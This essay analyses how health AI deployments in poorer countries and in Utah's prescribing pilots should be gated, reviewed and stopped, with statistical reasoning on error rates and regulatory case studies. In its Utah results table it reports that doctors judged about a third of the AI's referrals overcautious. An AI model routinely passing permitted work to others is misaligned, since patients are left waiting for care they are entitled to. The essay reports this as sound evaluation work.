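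Wanting a system and being unable to object to it are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Sands expects health AI to spread faster in poorer countries, partly because there is less regulation and because nobody will resist a machine that fills a vacant job. He may well be right, and filling a vacancy is a real benefit. But where a radiologist's job is vacant, there is also no radiologist to notice the AI's mistakes. A developer who finds a place easy to work in should check whether people there want the system or whether nobody is in a position to object.

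One way to tell whether people can fairly be asked to go first is to ask whether they would still agree if they had a lawyer and a decent alternative. Many patients in an overloaded clinic might still accept a tool that helps the nurse, but hardly anyone would have volunteered for Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme.

### Is "better than nothing" good enough?

Sands told the same meeting about mobile clinics that screen Sudanese refugees in Chad for tuberculosis. The clinics have no radiologists, so "there is no alternative" to AI for reading the X-rays. Requiring the AI to be as accurate as a good hospital would leave the refugees with no screening. As an argument about accuracy, this is persuasive, provided the rest of the care is in place.

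Suppose the clinics screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. An AI that finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people would flag 90 sick people and 1,980 healthy ones. If a laboratory can test everyone who is flagged, the clinics find 90 patients they would otherwise miss. If there is no laboratory and staff treat everyone who is flagged, then for each sick person they treat, they give 22 healthy people months of drugs that can damage the liver. The AI would also clear ten sick people, who may then ignore their cough for longer than if nobody had screened them.

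It also matters why the alternative to AI is nothing. Horizon 1000 averages $25,000 per clinic, which would pay five nurses for a year if each cost $5,000. The clinic can't hire nurses instead, because part of the $25,000 comes as technology and donors decide how the rest is spent. Western governments have also cut billions of dollars in aid. AI may be better than what clinics have after those cuts and still not be the best use of donors' money.

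Researchers had a similar dispute in the 1990s over HIV trials. A long course of the drug AZT cut transmission from mother to baby by about two-thirds, but it cost roughly $800, which few poor countries could afford. Researchers in Africa and Asia tested a shorter, cheaper course against a placebo. In 1997 the American physicians Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe called such trials unethical because the women on placebo went without a treatment known to work. The trials' defenders replied that these women would have had no treatment anyway and that their countries needed to know whether the short course was better than nothing. The short course halved transmission in a trial in Thailand.

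The result was useful, but it doesn't settle whether the placebo was necessary. A comparison with the long course could have shown how much less protection the cheaper course gave, though it would have shown less directly how the cheaper course compared with no treatment. A host faces a similar choice when it decides what the comparison group for an AI will get. If there is already money for a proven improvement, such as same-day results from a person, withholding that improvement to make the AI look better would be hard to defend.

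A baseline of "nothing" can also go out of date. Cullinan reports that Rwanda set out to quadruple its health workforce in four years and has nearly done so. A tool that is better than having no clinician in 2026 may have to be compared with a trained nurse in 2028, so the host should measure the baseline again each year.

Poor existing care can therefore justify a less accurate system, but it doesn't justify telling people less, checking fewer results or offering no redress. People who can't get a second opinion need these protections more. The protections cost money, and requiring years of follow-up on every patient could end a project that would have saved lives. Phoning a random sample of patients is a cheaper way to find out whether the system is harming them.

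### Questions for the developer

A host community has the most influence before it signs. It can ask the developer, and any donor or government that speaks on its behalf, to answer these questions in writing.

1. Why did you choose us, and which other places did you consider? Would you use this version, with its present error rate, on patients in your own country?
2. Which of our problems does it address, and who here said that it was a priority?
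3. What else could we do with the same money? How much of the offer is cash, and how much is credit for your own product?
4. What happens to someone who says no? Will they get the same care or payment, and as quickly?
5. How will people learn that an AI affected their case, and will the notice be in a language they read?
6. Who can overturn a wrong result, and how long will it take? Will treatment or payments continue during the appeal?
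7. If several people win the same kind of appeal, who will look for others with the same problem?
8. Who will evaluate the system, who pays them, and can they publish without your permission?
9. Who will compensate people it harms, including those who never used it?
10. What will it cost us each year once the funding ends? Can we take our records to another supplier?
11. If the trial leads to a better version, when will we get it and at what price?

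## Set the terms for starting, widening and stopping

A developer's answers to a host community and its promises about safety aren't binding until they are in a contract, a permit or a law. Before anyone switches the system on, the developer, the host and the regulator should agree on gates, which are conditions the system must meet before its use widens or people stop reviewing its work. They should also agree on stopping rules, which are conditions for pausing or ending the deployment. It is harder to be strict later, when the developer has customers and the host has moved its staff to other jobs.

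### Narrow approvals for drugs and devices

Medical regulators have long let some products start with a few patients who badly need them, on less evidence than usual. Between 2014 and 2016 the European Medicines Agency piloted a staged version called adaptive pathways. A company would first seek approval for a small group of patients with few other options, then widen the approval as evidence came in from further trials and ordinary use. The agency received 62 proposals and discussed 18 in detail. It found many companies vague about how they would use evidence from ordinary use, although the early approval depended on that evidence arriving. Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016) objected in *"Adaptive Pathways" to Drug Authorisation* that companies often finish promised studies late or never, and that regulators find it hard to withdraw a drug once patients are taking it.

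In the United States, a 2016 law created a limited-population pathway for drugs against serious bacterial and fungal infections. Companies can rely on smaller trials, and the label must carry the words "Limited Population". In 2019 the FDA used this pathway to approve pretomanid, part of a treatment for tuberculosis that resists most other drugs. In the main trial, treatment had succeeded for 95 of 107 patients (89%) six months after it ended. The trial had no comparison group, but earlier treatments had done so badly that the improvement was hard to doubt.

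The label does not stop a doctor from prescribing pretomanid to someone outside the limited population, because American doctors may generally use an approved drug as they see fit. A developer can build an AI that will not run for a patient outside the approved group, so a narrow approval is easier to enforce for an AI than for a drug, provided the limit works.

American medical device makers have a similar route, the humanitarian device exemption, for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. The maker has to show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk, but not that the device is effective. In most cases it can't sell the device at a profit, and an ethics committee usually has to approve the device's use at each hospital.

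One such device was the Wingspan stent, which props open narrowed arteries in the brain. The FDA allowed it in 2005 for patients who kept having strokes despite drug treatment. Six years later, a randomised trial of 451 patients compared stenting plus drugs with drugs alone. Within 30 days, 14.7% of the stent group had a stroke or died, compared with 5.8% of the drugs-only group. The trial covered a somewhat broader group of patients than the approval did, and the FDA responded by narrowing the approved use instead of withdrawing the device.

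The limits on the Wingspan stent kept down the number of people exposed, but they didn't show whether it worked. Doctors could easily have blamed a stroke after the procedure on the underlying disease. A permit for a limited initial deployment should therefore state who will run a comparison, who will pay for it and when the permit lapses if no results appear.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that relaxes a rule for a named trial, under supervision and for a limited time. It is useful where the law blocks a use outright, such as when only a licensed person may prescribe medication. The Utah Code, for example, allows a company to sign an agreement with the state to deploy an AI despite a law that might otherwise prevent it.

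The regulator hopes to learn from the trial whether to change the rule. Economic models of limited trials usually assume this learning happens, but in practice it depends on what the regulator makes the company report. The company gains customers and a record it can show to other governments. Both have some reason to want the trial to go well, so neither should be the only judge of the results.

The European Union's AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the deadline by a year. Spain had already chosen 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to other people. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a serious risk that the company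 can't reduce.

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the sandbox a flawed regulatory playbook for AI that does a doctor's work. Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AI to meet a common standard of readiness first, as doctors do before they get a licence. A licence would be better protection if anyone knew what the exam should contain. A sandbox could help to answer that if it is run well enough that the regulator doesn't have to rely mainly on the company's word.

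### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah let an AI made by the company Doctronic begin renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The terms are in the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

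The original drug list has 192 entries, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives, melatonin and vitamin E. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache pill containing the barbiturate butalbital.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database, and the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

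Human review loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each one afterwards. Then doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score.

Each group of drugs now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must also approve the move. The first phase originally ended after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state has changed the terms. The signed agreement has 250 patients in total, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that doctors would check the first 250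 prescriptions in each class.

The change matters because only five of the 192 entries are drugs that prevent blood clots, where a mistake can cause a fatal bleed. If patients asked for every drug equally often, the first 250 prescriptions would include six or seven for these five, so Doctronic could have moved on with almost no evidence about its most dangerous renewals. The original list sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the state uses the same groups, doctors will check 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

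Even people close to the pilot describe the next phase differently. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two, while the agreement requires a doctor to check all of them. A condition for widening a pilot is of little use if the people applying it disagree about what it requires.

### Who judged the first results

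In May the state published results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows.

| Step | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI advised renewal (72%) | 720 |
| First doctor agreed (91% of the 720) | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed (97% of the 720) | 698 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the request to a doctor (28%) | 280 |
| Doctor thought this was overcautious (31% of the 280) | 87 |

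When the first doctor disagreed with the AI, they usually wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI's mistakes also tended to be on the cautious side, which is better for a new system. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

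The main weakness is that Doctronic's own doctors did the judging, and even honest doctors may share the company's view of what counts as an acceptable renewal. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

The 97% is also biased in the AI's favor, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, and so could reverse an objection to a renewal but not an approval. If a second doctor had also checked the 655 renewals that the first approved and objected to 9% of them, another 59 would be in doubt. A fairer design would send a random sample of all cases to two doctors who don't know what the AI advised.

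Both doctors also worked from the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might approve the renewal for the same reason it did. Agreement between them can't reveal this kind of error, but phoning the patient or checking the patient's medical records might.

The results would not have met the standard that Utah set for another company, Legion Health. Legion's AI must reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The percentages may not be comparable, because asking for a laboratory result is milder than calling a renewal wrong. Doctronic has no published pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether 91% was good enough.

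About three months after the pilot's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. Most measures of benefit were due in later phases. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, which the office thought posed little danger to typical users.

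### The medical board and the patients' records

On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. It argued that a refill is a medical decision, because the doctor has to consider side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps getting refills without that check could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

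The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the officials in charge replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also noted that the board's role is advisory and invited it to review the data and future proposals. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

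The reply answers the danger in April well, but the board's objection applies mostly to what happens after the first phase. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, makes this point about the whole design, saying that human review becomes occasional as the AI takes over. A better compromise might have been to let the first phase continue and promise not to begin the second until the board had seen the independent evaluation.

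A more specific dispute concerns medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full record can also show that their kidneys are failing, that they are pregnant or that a hospital told them to stop the drug last week. Critics wanted the state to require access to these records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers three options:

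- **Require it.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's record or the patient had a free video appointment.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and record the reason if a patient declined both.
- **Change nothing.**

The office recommended the second option. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people who would gain most. Other channels also work with limited information. For instance, Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records without asking the prescriber.

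The memorandum acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, but the AI has only a text conversation. Old test results also matter most in long-term disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot is for.

The office gave two reasons why requiring records would add little safety. The first was that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but the same memorandum proposed requiring current test results for three drugs on the list that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) and for the diuretic chlorthalidone. The second was that doctors were reviewing every renewal in advance, which stops being true when the second phase begins. The state could reasonably encourage access to records in the first phase and require it, or a video appointment, before a higher-risk group of drugs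 moves to the second phase.

The memorandum also addressed Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the first clause and waiving the cap for the pilot's renewals. It would have been better to read the terms before the launch, as Utah's agreement for a later pilot requires.

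### Nolla's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions for it. Starting a treatment is riskier than continuing one, so the limits are tighter. The AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause serious birth defects.

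The review also loosens in steps. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks only a sample. The state's own description is stricter in places. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. The second stage can begin only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are facts, such as pregnancy, that should always block a prescription. In the third stage, at least 10% of cases must be checked each month.

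| | Doctor approves in advance | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks | Published pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | 5% to 10% a month | None |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Random monthly sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th | At least 10% a month | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

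Nolla's pilot has a proper stopping rule as well. The company must report a severe injury, a critical failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to approving every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service and requires it to submit those terms for review before launch. The permission lasts 12 months.

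Requiring 95% agreement is a weak test on its own, because a minor disagreement about the strength of a cream counts the same as a missed pregnancy. The rule about hard stops is more useful, but if only ten of the first 100 patients have a condition that should block the prescription, the AI has just ten chances to miss one. An AI that misses a quarter of such conditions would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Before launch, staff could also test the AI on 100 invented patients with hard stops, at no risk to anyone.

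### What a clean record can rule out

Each of these gates opens after a fixed number of cases, so it helps to know what that number can establish. Suppose an AI makes a serious error at a rate *p*, independently in each case. Its chance of making none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

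The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If *n* cases produce no errors, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/*n*.

| Cases without a serious error | Rules out rates above | Chance that an AI with a 1% error rate gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
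| 250 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | almost none |

Nolla's first gate therefore can't rule out a serious error rate of one in 40 prescriptions. That may be acceptable for a mild cream, with a doctor still checking afterwards. Doctronic's first 1,250 patients could rule out a rate above 0.24%, but if the AI then renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, there could still be up to 240 serious errors annually. Whether this is tolerable depends on how many errors doctors make on the same task, which Utah's results don't include.

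The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, a clean record in 250 cases rules out only error rates above 2.4%. If they find an error, the limit rises: one error in 250 cases is compatible with a rate of up to 1.9%, and two errors with a rate of up to 2.5%. The cases also have to resemble the later ones, because a record from 250 healthy 30-year-olds is very weak evidence about the error rate for 80-year-olds who take nine drugs.

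### California's 50,000 miles

California issues permits for driverless cars in stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public service. Under rules the state adopted in 2026, a developer must drive at least 50,000 test miles in each testing stage before it can apply for the next. The state can also take back part of a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

By Waymo's benchmark across its five cities, an average human driver would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, so most people would also finish without one. By the rule of three, a record with no injury crashes rules out only rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human average. A car five times as dangerous as a human driver would still have a 39% chance of finishing without an injury crash.

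The 50,000-mile minimum helps find common problems, but it doesn't prove that a car is safe. A car that gets confused once every 5,000 miles would do so about ten times over that distance. In the first phase, the safety driver prevents most crashes, so the regulator learns more from how often the driver had to take over, and why, than from the crash count. The state can also ask for other evidence before it issues a permit.

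Evidence about deaths takes far longer to gather. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. That figure comes from applying the same rule to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Waymo's cars had driven about 275 million miles by June 2026, but they used many versions of the software, and most of those miles came after the service had opened to the public.

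Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release, and that developers and regulators need other methods. So for rare and severe harms, a gate based on counting cases also needs staged tests, records of near misses and tight limits on exposure.

### A model set of gates and stopping rules

The table lists possible terms for an AI that renews prescriptions in one region. The numbers are illustrative, and a host would choose its own after measuring the baseline.

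| Term | Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Outsiders have tested the limits, and staff can take back all the work within a day | The host lets the staff go a year later |
| **Gate 1:** doctors stop approving in advance and review afterwards | No serious error in 300 cases for each group of drugs | Reviewers approve out of habit, or the first patients are unusually healthy |
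| **Gate 2:** doctors stop reviewing every case and check a sample | No serious error in the next 1,200 cases for each group | The developer fails, makes a small change and tries again until it passes |
| **Sampling** | Outside doctors check 200 random cases a month | The sample misses errors that affect few patients |
| **Emergency stop** | If the AI may have caused a death or serious injury, doctors approve every case again from that day | Nobody connects the injury with the AI |
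| **Rate stop** | Four or more serious errors in 600 sampled cases pause the AI | Three months pass before there are 600 cases |
| **Reset** | A new model, drug group or source of data goes back to gate 1 | The model's supplier changes it without telling the host |
| **Expiry** | Permission ends after 12 months unless the regulator renews it on published results | Patients depend on the AI by then, so renewal becomes a formality |

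Gate 1 rules out error rates above 1%, and gate 2 rules out rates above 0.25%. If reviewers catch only two-thirds of the errors the host plants in drills, gate 1 needs 450 cases instead of 300.

Repeated attempts seriously weaken any gate that demands a perfect record. An AI with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing gate 1 on a single attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The terms should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the developer to publish the failed ones.

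Requiring zero errors also blocks good systems. An AI that makes one serious error per 1,000 cases would fail gate 2 about 70% of the time, despite being well within the limit of 0.25%. The parties could agree to extend the run from 1,200 cases to 1,900 if the AI makes a single error. This would raise that AI's chance of passing from 30% to 48%, while an AI right at the limit would pass 8% of the time instead of 5%. That seems a fair trade, but only if the parties agree to it before seeing the error.

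The rate stop involves a similar choice. An AI with an error rate of 0.2% would trigger it by chance in about 3% of quarters, while one that had deteriorated to 1% would trigger it in 85%. Lowering the threshold to three errors would catch more deteriorated systems, but it would also pause the 0.2% system in about 12% of quarters, and after several false alarms people start looking for reasons to ignore the next one.

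Random sampling can easily miss a fault that affects only a small group of patients. If 1% of patients take a particular blood thinner, a monthly sample of 200 will include about two of them. The host should check a larger share of such cases, and phone some patients a month later to ask what happened. It can also ask local hospitals to record whether someone who arrives with a bleed got their last prescription from the AI, because otherwise no one may link the bleed to the prescription.

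Resets are unpopular because they take time and delay improvements, and correcting the spelling of a drug's name shouldn't require 300 new cases. But a developer allowed to decide which changes are minor will probably classify most of them that way. Mello, a Stanford professor who advises Utah's programme, warned in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool without the same scrutiny. A workable rule is to rerun a fixed set of several thousand stored cases after every change, and to send the AI back to gate 1 if its advice changes in more than a handful of them or if it gains a new power.

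Someone also has to be willing to stop the deployment, and each party may have a reason not to. The developer would lose revenue, the host would have to find staff at short notice, and the regulator may have promoted the trial. Utah's office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, but fostering innovation is one of its three aims. An automatic pause avoids part of this problem, because the AI loses its authority when the count reaches the threshold, and the people who want to restore that authority have to justify it. Someone who doesn't gain from a restart, such as a medical board, should decide whether to allow it.

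A pause can hurt people too. If 5,000 patients rely on the AI for blood-pressure pills, some will run out within days of a sudden stop. Utah pharmacists can dispense up to 30 days of many drugs in an emergency, which would give doctors time to work through the queue. Before gate 1, the host should rehearse a sudden stop by switching the AI off without warning on an ordinary weekday and counting how many patients still get their pills on time.
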